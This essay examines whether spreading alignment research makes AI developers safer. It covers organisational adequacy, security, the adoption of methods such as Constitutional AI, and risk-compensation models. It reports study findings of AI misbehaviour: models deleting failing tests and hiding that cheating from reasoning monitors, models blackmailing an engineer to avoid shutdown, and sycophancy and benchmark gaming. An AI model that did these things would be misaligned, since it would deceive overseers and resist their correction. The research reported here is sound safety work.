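The benefit of reaching a group with alignment research is the chance that it builds AGI first, multiplied by how much the research would lower its risk of disaster if it does. Suppose, for illustration, that a start-up has a 10% chance of being first and the research would cut its risk from 90% to 80%. Making the research famous enough to reach the start-up would then lower the total risk by one percentage point. If the start-up would cause a disaster with or without the research, the gain is zero. The argument from inadequacy assumes that this is true of every group that would notice the research only if it were famous.

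A group whose engineers have never heard of alignment is very probably inadequate when it starts, because it can't have a technical leader who invents deep new safety measures. But the argument holds only if the group also stays inadequate after it hears of alignment, and if inadequate groups are all equally doomed.

Yudkowsky comes close to believing that they are. He thinks a project has almost no chance of success if its ideas reach the general machine learning community. His grades therefore describe an organisation's progress, and he never claims that an "improving" project is much less likely to destroy the world than a "token" one.

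Operational security fits this all-or-nothing picture best. If someone steals a group's system, better alignment research may not help, because the thief can remove whatever the research added. But the thief also wants a system that follows instructions, and so has a selfish reason to keep an alignment method that barely reduces performance. Yudkowsky expects the necessary methods to limit capability severely, so he would expect the thief to discard them. Nobody yet knows how much aligning an AGI would limit its capability, so it is too early to say that alignment research does no good when an insecure group adopts it.

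The other conditions look more like matters of degree. A board on which five of nine members understand the danger is better than one on which nobody does. A company that expects some trouble from its AI will run tests that a complacent company would skip, and some of those tests will find problems. Such partial measures lower the risk unless alignment is so hard that partial competence never succeeds. Yudkowsky believes roughly that, but it is a claim about the difficulty of the technical problem, and a list of organisational conditions can't establish it.

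Published work might also help a group acquire the security mindset it lacks. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky gives no clear instructions for developing this mindset, and proposed spreading it to a large share of the people who work on capabilities. A reader who reviewed the document a year later found it more immediately helpful for understanding the case for AI risk than any other single text. The argument from inadequacy leaves out this kind of effect, though the evidence here is only one reader who was already on a forum about AI risk.

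MIRI's staff still saw some value in publicity. Bensinger agreed that outcomes would probably be better if knowledge of alignment were widespread rather than confined to a few large organisations, provided that spreading it didn't bring AGI much closer. He said MIRI had released a five-year-old draft because its staff had failed for years to produce a rewrite they liked, and because by 2022 they thought humanity's chances would improve if more people discussed the problem candidly.

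### Why persuasion may not be enough

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about newcomers because of what he calls Graham's Design Paradox, after the programmer and essayist Paul Graham. A company with no taste in design needs a good designer but can't tell which applicants are good. Similarly, a leader who has never thought hard about how AI could go wrong can't distinguish a researcher with useful fears from an executive who makes empty statements about safety. People with ordinary paranoia may still fail to recognise the deeper kind, and they usually don't notice that they are missing anything.

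He concludes that if someone persuades one more wealthy person, company or government to start an AGI project, that project will by default have an inadequate alignment mindset. Its leaders will hire a safety team, read its reports and feel reassured, without being able to tell whether the work is any good.

This is a strong reason not to recruit new builders, and people worried about AI have founded AGI companies. It is a weaker reason not to inform existing builders. Kosoy was thinking of groups that will build AGI anyway. If such a group hires a mediocre safety team because alignment has become respectable, it may gain little, but the hiring doesn't create another AGI project. The main danger is that the team makes the group's leaders overconfident.

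Fame could even make it harder to choose the right people. When few people have heard of a subject, those who apply for a job in it tend to care about it. Once it is prestigious, the leader in Yudkowsky's example has hundreds of candidates with respectable publications and still can't tell which are good. But a famous field also has more people who can judge each other's work, and a leader who doesn't know the subject can ask several of them. Yudkowsky advises anyone determined to attempt the task to begin by talking to a brilliant computer security researcher, which suggests that a newcomer can get at least some of the missing judgement from an established profession.

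Yudkowsky doesn't think better organisations would be enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he blames his grim outlook mainly on technical difficulties. Even a handful of well-coordinated projects, he argues, couldn't stop somebody else from building AGI a few months or years later. If so, the six conditions are necessary for survival but not sufficient, and humanity most needs a technical idea it doesn't have. Bensinger thought a good way to find one was for hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches. That is a reason to make the field better known even if no AGI group meets the six conditions. But Bensinger also complained that nearly everyone working full-time on the problem made assumptions too optimistic for their results to be useful.

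### Objections to the standard

Research closure conflicts with the open publication that makes a field well known. A project that meets Yudkowsky's condition withholds anything that might add capability, which could include much of its alignment research. The best-run project could therefore make the most important alignment discoveries and share few of them, while its careless rivals learn from whatever less cautious researchers publish. A project could reduce this problem by publishing methods that add little capability, but it would have to judge which methods those are.

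One commenter objected that secrecy produces groupthink. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's position, because an alignment mindset consists largely of noticing mistakes that others have missed. Another commenter pointed out that researchers can leave even a perfectly secure project and take what they know to a competitor or a company of their own.

The standard also depends on particular people. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that, as things stood, a new project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, to get the alignment mindset right. That may have been true, but nobody else can check it, because by his own account people without the mindset can't recognise who has it. They have no better reason to trust Yudkowsky than to trust a confident rival. By 2022, according to Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past alignment research had failed and knew of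 no new direction promising enough to spend their own time on, so a project that had trusted them completely would still have lacked a solution.

Mitchell Porter, another participant in the discussion, objected to the assumption that there would be one leading project. He argued that a small group using a controllable AGI to prevent everyone else from building one becomes a kind of world government, and would be strongly tempted to use its power for other things. He preferred to work out in advance how to give an AGI humane goals, then spread that knowledge so widely that whoever builds the first one already knows what to do. Unlike Yudkowsky's plan, which requires a large part of alignment research to be secret, Porter's requires the research to be widely known.

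Bensinger replied that Porter's plan would take too long. He expected that fully aligning an AGI with human values would require decades of experience with working AGIs, and he thought AGI might be only 8 or 25 years away. A limited system could give people time to do that work. He denied that this amounted to seizing the world for private benefit, since the group would be trying to prevent extinction and let humanity decide its own future afterwards. He explained why Yudkowsky wants one careful project in the lead, but not how outsiders could be sure that the leading project was the careful one.

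Yudkowsky acknowledges some of the difficulty, warning that failed attempts to create a single good project could leave behind even worse competitors. This makes the standard more useful for judging existing groups than for founding a new one.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can observe a company's resources fairly well, and parts of its command structure and its commitment to the common good. The most systematic attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

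The evidence behind the grades is directly relevant to several of Yudkowsky's conditions, but the grades themselves don't measure operational adequacy. Ten of the 37 indicators concern openness, and one of those rewards a company for answering the institute's own survey. The panel also relied mainly on public documents and had to accept companies' descriptions of themselves as true.

As for who has command, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Meta's safety framework gives its board no power over decisions to deploy a model. Anthropic did best on governance, with a B, and its framework names an officer responsible for applying it. None of these arrangements resembles having a board that would let its engineers prepare to erase the company's most valuable asset.

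Changes of ownership could move companies further away from that. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit foundation still controls it, but investors and staff own most of the shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in May 2026, according to No Smoke Sport's *Anthropic disables Claude Fable 5 models over US export control order* (2026). A listed company's board can still care about safety, and the company has to disclose more about who controls it. But a listing also brings in shareholders who bought the stock to make money and would lose a great deal if the engineers erased the disks.

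A government can also take over some of the command. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the apparent reason as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company thought it minor and had found that other public models could do the same things. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used a letter to one company, requiring a licence before any foreigner got access. The department ended the order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export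 controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.

Yudkowsky had feared that an outside authority would undo a project's safety measures, but in this case the government took a model away because it distrusted those measures. A government with that power might stop a careless company, but it can also interrupt a careful one, and an order that excludes foreign staff could exclude the people testing the model. Outsiders had trouble judging which had happened, because officials had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared. Most of what the public knew about the reasons came from Anthropic, which was not a neutral source.

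Commitment to the common good is easiest to judge when a company has to give something up for it. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed bans on military work since 2024. All four have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a danger threshold, and in some cases they now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this system of voluntary pledges began to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

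The leading companies have money, talent and computing power far beyond Yudkowsky's token grade for resources. But a company with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be well ahead, so one that promises to pause only if its competitors do probably thinks they are close behind. Even the richest groups therefore don't seem to meet Yudkowsky's last condition.

### What outsiders have to guess

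Security is much harder to judge from outside. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't assess how well companies protect their weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

Security specialists use a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is for the most determined efforts of the most capable states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimates that most leading companies are finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, but stresses that companies don't publish this. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3 and notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in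 2023. Both are outside estimates, but the two sources agree that a major government could probably break in. Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade requires that such a government couldn't routinely break in unnoticed, so the companies are most likely somewhere between "improving" and "adequate".

Research closure is even harder to achieve, because people can remember ideas and pass them on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways in which the techniques behind AI progress could leak, including conference talks, visible screens and casual conversation. The experts consulted for the paper thought that human spies and weaknesses in staff and procedures were a serious threat even from adversaries with modest means. The paper's main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know all of it, which is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2017.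 At the highest levels of security, companies would need shielded buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and some of that may be impossible without a government's help.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of better methods cut the requirement to an eighth, and a competitor who steals them gets the same reduction without doing the research. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

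A competitor may not need to breach a group's security, because it can use *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. This is one government's accusation against a rival country's companies, although OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints about three of them.

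Yudkowsky's guarded server room would not prevent distillation, because copiers can do it by asking the model questions, as any customer can. He imagined a group that keeps its AGI to itself while it prepares. Today's companies fund their research by selling access to their best models, so they can't follow that plan without giving up much of their income. According to RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked To China*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation can remove a model's built-in safeguards. This resembles the leak Yudkowsky feared but is milder, because the copier has to keep asking questions to keep up and gets only an imitation, which may lack some of the original's abilities.

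An alignment mindset is the hardest requirement for outsiders to check. They can read a company's papers and count its safety staff, but neither shows whose view prevails when the safety team objects to a profitable release. The expert panel gave its lowest marks for preparing for extreme risks from future systems, with a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, a D for Google DeepMind and an F for everyone else. It found that even the top three had no explicit safety strategy. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished some of their work only after its staff were already using a model widely, which is late if the model might be dangerous before its release. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, by a physicist whose former colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles, treats the gap between that kind of engineering and AGI development as an indictment of OpenAI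 and every other group racing to build AGI.

The panel's experts also disagreed with the companies about which safety work is worth doing. One rejected interpretability as a main strategy because finding a fault doesn't prevent it. Another thought alignment was inadequate as the main strategy, and argued that some of the worst harms so far came from chatbots that were too eager to please their users. Many alignment researchers would answer that such chatbots aren't aligned. A newly persuaded company that asked experts to help choose its safety team would have to decide which of them to believe.

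## Do AGI developers adopt published alignment research, and does adoption make them safer?

AGI developers adopt published alignment research, sometimes within a year, and Chinese companies have used some of the same methods as their American competitors. It is harder to show that adoption makes them safer. A company may want a method only because it improves the product, and one that wants the safety may treat it as justification for building something more powerful.

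Most of the evidence for adoption comes from companies' own technical reports, which cite the papers their staff drew on. Companies can leave out whatever they like, and the reports don't show what the engineers would have invented without those papers.

### Written rules and feedback from AI

RLHF requires people to rate many answers. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, a method that gives much of this work to a model. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. The model answers a provocative question, criticises its own answer against a principle, and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness, so researchers call this stage training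 on AI feedback.

Anthropic also borrowed some of DeepMind's written rules for the constitution it made public in May 2023. DeepMind had used the rules a few months earlier to train a chatbot called Sparrow, with people checking its answers against them.

Google adopted Constitutional AI, which uses AI feedback in training, within a year of its publication. In *RLAIF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback. People liked the resulting summaries about equally. In a dialogue test, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback model. The AI ratings also cost less than a tenth as much as human ratings. Google wrote in its first Gemini technical report, in December 2023, that it had drawn on Constitutional AI, using its own content policies as the constitution. It reported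 that its safety measures as a whole dealt with most of the harmful text it had identified, without noticeably reducing helpfulness.

OpenAI published the Model Spec, its own statement of how its models should behave, in May 2024. That December it described a way of teaching models the text of its safety rules and training them to reason about the rules before answering. It is unclear whether this counts as adoption, since OpenAI already had internal guidelines for its human raters and might have published such a document without Anthropic's example. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from a research programme run by Anthropic, uses OpenAI's name, "Model Spec", as the general term for this kind of document.

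The method reached open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, at about the same time. In February 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, repeated Anthropic's procedure on a small model from Mistral and released the code. It also tried a second constitution, written to make the model sarcastic like xAI's chatbot Grok. That also worked, because the procedure trains a model to follow whatever principles it is given.

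In China, DeepSeek credited Constitutional AI in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had the model vote on the quality of its own answers to questions with no checkable solution, and reported much better scores in subjective evaluations. Moonshot AI described a similar method for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Kimi graded its own answers against written rubrics, the core ones covering clarity, fluent conversation and objectivity. Moonshot acknowledged that this grading could favour answers that sounded confident even when the question was ambiguous.

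These companies used a safety method mainly to make a better chatbot, and Moonshot's grading may have slightly discouraged honesty. Kosoy's argument for making alignment research famous depends on developers learning what a method is for when they learn the method. DeepSeek and Moonshot could read Anthropic's reasons as easily as its procedure, but they were free to write constitutions about other things.

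### Leaving the model's reasoning alone

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it will get past a failing test by deleting it, a second model monitoring the reasoning can flag this. An obvious next step is to penalise such reasoning during training.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and wrote openly about cheating in its reasoning. When they penalised these thoughts, the model learned to leave them out but kept cheating. They advised developers not to put strong pressure on a model's reasoning, even if this meant hiding the raw text from users. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere jointly asked developers to consider how their training choices affect whether a model's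 reasoning remains useful as a warning sign. The next month, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models and said it had put no direct pressure on their reasoning.

DeepSeek had done the opposite in January 2025, two months before OpenAI's paper came out. In the last stage of training its R1 model, it checked the reasoning as well as the final answer for harmful content. It also rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, although this made performance slightly worse. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning to users, so it had a commercial motive to make that text readable and inoffensive. It made this choice before anyone had published advice against it, so the choice shows what a sensible developer may do by default.

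A developer that penalised incriminating thoughts and then looked only at the model's reasoning could easily conclude, wrongly, that the cheating had stopped. After reading OpenAI's paper, the developer would know to check the model's actions as well.

### Tests that other developers can run

Anthropic's 2025 case study of *agentic misalignment* put models in fictional dilemmas where they could protect themselves by doing something terrible. Models from across the industry sometimes did so, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In one version of the test, DeepSeek-R1 chose blackmail 79% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 chose it 96% of the time. Anthropic released the code so others could repeat the experiment.

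In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal alignment tests on each other's models. That October, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour in long simulated conversations. The UK's AI Security Institute was among its first users.

Researchers can test a developer's model even if the developer takes no interest in the test. Anthropic didn't need DeepSeek to adopt any alignment research to find that R1 would blackmail people, and customers and governments could read the result too. But testing alone doesn't make R1 behave better. DeepSeek would have to read the result and think the problem was worth fixing.

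Model cards are an older example of an easy practice that spread widely. Researchers at Google proposed them in 2019 as short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs. Google's *AI Responsibility 2024 Update* (2024) compares them to nutrition labels and reports that companies across the industry adopted them. Google is praising its own work, but model cards are common. They may have spread because a company can fill one in after it has made every important decision.

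### Do cheap methods spread faster?

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system aligned. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which uses the term "safety tax", models competitors that each divide their spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which makes them more competitive. In such a model, a developer can't use what it spends on safety to get ahead.

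Most of the methods above have a low alignment tax. The tax for AI feedback may even be negative, since it is cheaper than human feedback and often improves the product. AI feedback has spread across companies and countries, as has RLHF, which also made chatbots more useful. Leaving a model's reasoning alone takes almost no computing power, but it is awkward for a company that wants to show the reasoning to its customers. The clearest public sign that a developer follows this advice comes from OpenAI, whose own researchers had given it.

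The leading companies have since weakened or dropped one of the most demanding safety measures, a promise to stop development when a system becomes too dangerous. This fits the idea that developers are less likely to adopt measures that demand more of them, though a handful of cases can't prove it. Companies advertise the methods that worked well, and a method may spread slowly for other reasons, such as being new, badly explained or useless.

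Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the loss of usefulness as one important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible inside a company, but perhaps not the main one. An executive may reject a measure that barely reduces usefulness because it implies that the product is dangerous, or accept one that reduces it substantially after a scandal. Redwood also points out that capability research can increase how much usefulness a developer is willing to give up for safety. A company comfortably ahead of what its customers need can sacrifice some usefulness more easily than one struggling to keep up.

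Outside pressure can also change the alignment tax. If customers or regulators refuse systems that nobody can show to be safe, developers would need a convincing alignment method to sell theirs. They would then have a selfish reason to pay for methods that look expensive today, but also to prefer whatever convinces the regulator most cheaply.

### What adoption has achieved

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's attempts to fix the behaviour it had found in its case study. Claude 4 was the first family of models whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and its staff found several problems, including blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older Claude models to see which kinds of training would help.

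The most direct approach, training a model on dilemmas much like those in the test, improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked far better, and reduced the model's misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Learning the reasons for good behaviour seems to have carried over to new situations better than practising the right answers did.

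Li and colleagues found something similar. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on invented documents that discuss a Model Spec. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which Spec their documents discussed. The technique also substantially reduced agentic misalignment, and the researchers published their code.

According to the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, three earlier academic papers compared adding good examples of AI behaviour to a model's training data with removing bad ones, and all three found that adding good examples mattered much more. Anthropic's approach fits those findings, but that doesn't prove its staff took the idea from them. A commenter on the post doubted that the results meant much for future systems, because a model might have learned either real ethical values or only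 something that happened to go with them in training. The two would look the same until the model met a situation in which they led to different behaviour.

That problem makes it harder to judge adoption by test scores. The more popular an alignment test becomes, the more developers will train their models to pass it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude, working by itself, trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. This could make alignment research much faster, but it could also produce models that behave well only on public benchmarks, like the models trained directly on test-like dilemmas.

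In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher judged that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", despite some problems, but didn't think this would automatically hold for more capable systems. That assessment seems fair. Published methods have measurably improved the behavior of today's models, at least at the companies that used them for that purpose. But there is not yet a published method that a developer could apply to an AGI and trust.

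### Risk compensation

Even an alignment method that works well might fail to make the world safer. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, begins by asking how this could happen. In its hypothetical example, researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems, and every company and government learns it, but the systems in use several years later are just as risky as before.

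Adopting alignment research may not make AGI developers safer if it leads to *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This is more tempting in AI because a company that accepts more risk may beat its rivals, and other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a formal version by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Each developer chooses a level of safety, which limits how well its system can perform. Higher performance gives the developer a better chance of winning if there is no disaster, but makes a disaster more likely, so it adds performance until a little more is not worth the extra danger. A safety breakthrough makes the system it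 had planned to build safer. It also reduces the danger of a more powerful system that the developer had rejected as too dangerous, so the developer may build that one instead.

Whether total risk falls depends on the size of two changes. The method removes some risk from the system the developer would have built anyway, and the extra performance adds some back. If *R* is the risk, *p* the performance the developer chooses and *m* the quality of the alignment method, then

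d*R*/d*m* = ∂*R*/∂*m* + (∂*R*/∂*p*) × (d*p*/d*m*)

A better alignment method makes a given system safer, but it may also lead the developer to choose more performance, which raises risk. Total risk falls when the first effect is larger. In the simplest case, where risk is proportional to performance, a method that halves the risk per unit of performance reduces total risk unless the developer responds by at least doubling performance.

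A developer's response can be sudden because it often chooses between only a few designs. Suppose a company can release a cautious system, which has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, or a powerful one, which has a 30% chance. If there is no disaster, the cautious system loses to a rival 60% of the time and the powerful one loses 40% of the time. The company counts a disaster as a loss of 100 and defeat by the rival as a loss of 60.

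The cautious system's expected loss is 39.2, of which 5 comes from disaster and 34.2 from defeat (0.95 × 0.6 × 60). The table shows what happens as alignment research makes the powerful system safer.

| Disaster risk of the powerful system | Its expected loss | What the company releases | Resulting disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46.8 | The cautious system | 5% |
| 15% | 35.4 | The powerful system | 15% |
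| 4% | 27.0 | The powerful system | 4% |

The company switches to the powerful system once research brings that system's risk below 20%. Halving the powerful system's risk from 30% to 15% therefore triples the actual risk, because without the research the company would have kept using a system with a 5% risk. After the switch, the research has increased the actual risk until it brings the powerful system's risk down to 5%, and any further improvement makes the company's choice safer than it would have been without the research.

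Now suppose the company counts defeat as a loss of 90. Its expected loss is 56.3 with the cautious system and 55.2 with the powerful one, so it releases the powerful system even at a 30% risk of disaster. Research that cuts the risk to 15% now halves the chance of disaster, so it helps with this reckless company even though it was harmful with a fairly careful one.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar result in a fuller model of two rival states. Each state gradually learns more about a dangerous technology and can deploy it now or wait until it knows how to use it safely. In one calculation, where the states are only mildly hostile and one is ahead, both hold back from deploying the most powerful version they have if doing so carries a risk above about 20%. Between 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind holds back. Below 17%, both always deploy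 their most powerful version. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% therefore moves both states from holding back to always deploying. When hostility is high, states use their most dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk.

The two models differ on how easily a safety improvement can raise total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise very unlikely in practice, because in the Trager model it requires the improvement to apply at every level of performance and the contest to have a particular mathematical form. More typically, competition in that model cancels some or all of the improvement's benefit. Total risk rises more easily in Stafford and colleagues' model, probably because states choose between a few distinct versions of the technology and can jump from one to the next. AI companies also release distinct models, but they can adjust each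 one's abilities, its safeguards and who may use it.

A developer that has reached the limit of its performance can't respond to extra safety by adding more. Trager and colleagues call this limit the *performance boundary*. A company that cares little about safety will already be close to it, so any alignment method it adopts reduces the risk. A small advance in alignment may increase the risk only at companies that had been holding back performance.

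In this model, careless groups benefit most reliably from alignment research, although Yudkowsky's conditions suggest that it is wasted on them. This complicates the argument about which groups should hear about the research. But it is hard to get careless groups to use it. A company at the performance boundary has shown that it won't give up performance for safety, so it will adopt only methods that barely reduce performance. Such methods are therefore worth much more than their modest effect on a careful company would suggest.

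The model also leaves out alignment research that moves the performance boundary. A method that makes AI models more useful, as RLHF did, gives even the most reckless developer more performance to gain by giving up safety. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, though less than among developers who had been holding back.

### Recent models of the race

Later economists have tried to estimate the size of these effects. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing laboratories during the period when AI comes to automate AI research. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. A disaster at any of them ruins all three, so each bears only part of the danger its speed creates but keeps the commercial advantage of arriving early.

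Gan starts from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, an assumption borrowed from another group's worked example rather than an estimate. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept to their old pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But in Gan's scenario they speed up, raising the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. On these assumptions, risk compensation substantially reduces the benefit of alignment research but is far from a reason to abandon it.

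In the same model, the research has a limited effect by itself. A common rule that slowed all three laboratories would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. Requiring each to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, would leave the risk at 53.6%, because they would put all the rest into racing. Gan's laboratories can't choose their own spending on safety and get no income from customers along the way, so the figures indicate only the direction and rough strength of the incentives.

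Some kinds of safety progress may even encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI while a safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady rate. Nothing goes wrong while both firms stay below the threshold, but above it they risk a disaster that would end both businesses. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with the threshold.

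The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs. Let *g* be the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain safe pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is no longer stable. Between the two cutoffs, either safe pacing or constant racing can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

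If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, and the danger is the same however far the firms go above the threshold, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A danger of 0.9 lies between them, so the firms might race or might pace. If alignment research makes the threshold rise faster, so that *g* = 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8. A danger of 0.9 now rules out constant racing, because safe development is faster and the firms gain less by racing. But if the research only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold, so that the danger falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while *g* stays at 0.5, the firms can no longer sustain pacing.

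The kind of safety the research provides matters. Developers have a reason to wait for a method that lets them build more capable systems safely, but a method that makes a reckless system somewhat less likely to cause a disaster removes part of their reason to be careful. Many methods probably do both, and a developer may not know in advance which effect will be larger.

Experiments with people suggest that a developer's position in the race also matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development earned a larger immediate payoff and moved them forward faster, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. Stafford and colleagues had predicted something similar for states,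 because a capable state that is behind may see cutting corners as its only way to win. The participants weren't risking anyone else's safety, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved if others had been at risk. But it suggests that the same alignment method could have different effects in the leading company and in the one just behind it.

### Openness about safety and openness about capabilities

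Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, distinguished several kinds of openness and concluded that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds (Bostrom, 2017). He thought developers should share what they know about risks and methods of control, and let outside researchers help. A project can more easily deceive itself about how safe its AI is than about how capable it is, because it gets feedback about capability sooner. Outsiders may correct that bias, and they may also care more about safety, since they don't stand to profit from the product.

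Bostrom was much more wary of openness about scientific ideas and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race becomes closer, and the leader loses the freedom to go slowly. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished, a leader that is only one month ahead can't wait for it without letting a less careful developer overtake. A close race also puts any developer whose safe AI runs more slowly than an unsafe one at a disadvantage, which makes a high alignment tax harder to accept. Bostrom added that this matters less for work published long before AGI, because the ideas would have spread by then anyway.

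He argued that openness about what AI systems can do helps governments and the public prepare, but may also make competitors race harder.

Research on risk compensation weakens the first of these conclusions. Stafford and colleagues warn that sharing a small safety advance with a rival can backfire if it persuades the rival to deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. They were thinking mainly of weapons, and their warning applies least to rivals who are already reckless. Bostrom's proviso about spillover is also hard to satisfy. Constitutional AI is a safety technique, but DeepSeek used it to raise the quality of its answers.

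Gan challenges the second conclusion. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately and in full, none could gain a lead by working faster, and each would share fully in the danger its discoveries created for everyone. The laboratories would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Bostrom expected openness to prevent the leader from pausing, but Gan finds that it removes the reason to hurry. They differ partly because Gan assumes a fixed set of competitors, while Bostrom feared that open research would bring in many more developers, at least one of whom wouldn't care about safety. Gan also acknowledges that real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals would read what they published. Each of these restores some of the incentive to race.

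The case for openness about what systems can do has become stronger. *Information in risky technology races*, which summarises another model of competition, finds that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least while development is at an early and uncertain stage. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar view by considering firms that can keep their newest systems secret for a time. The longer a rival takes to find out, the bigger the lead a firm can build by breaking a tacit agreement to go slowly, and the harder the agreement is to keep. Competitors can respond sooner if they know about each other's unreleased systems, and sharing that knowledge reveals much less than publishing the methods used to build them.

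## Has alignment research made people take AI risk more seriously?

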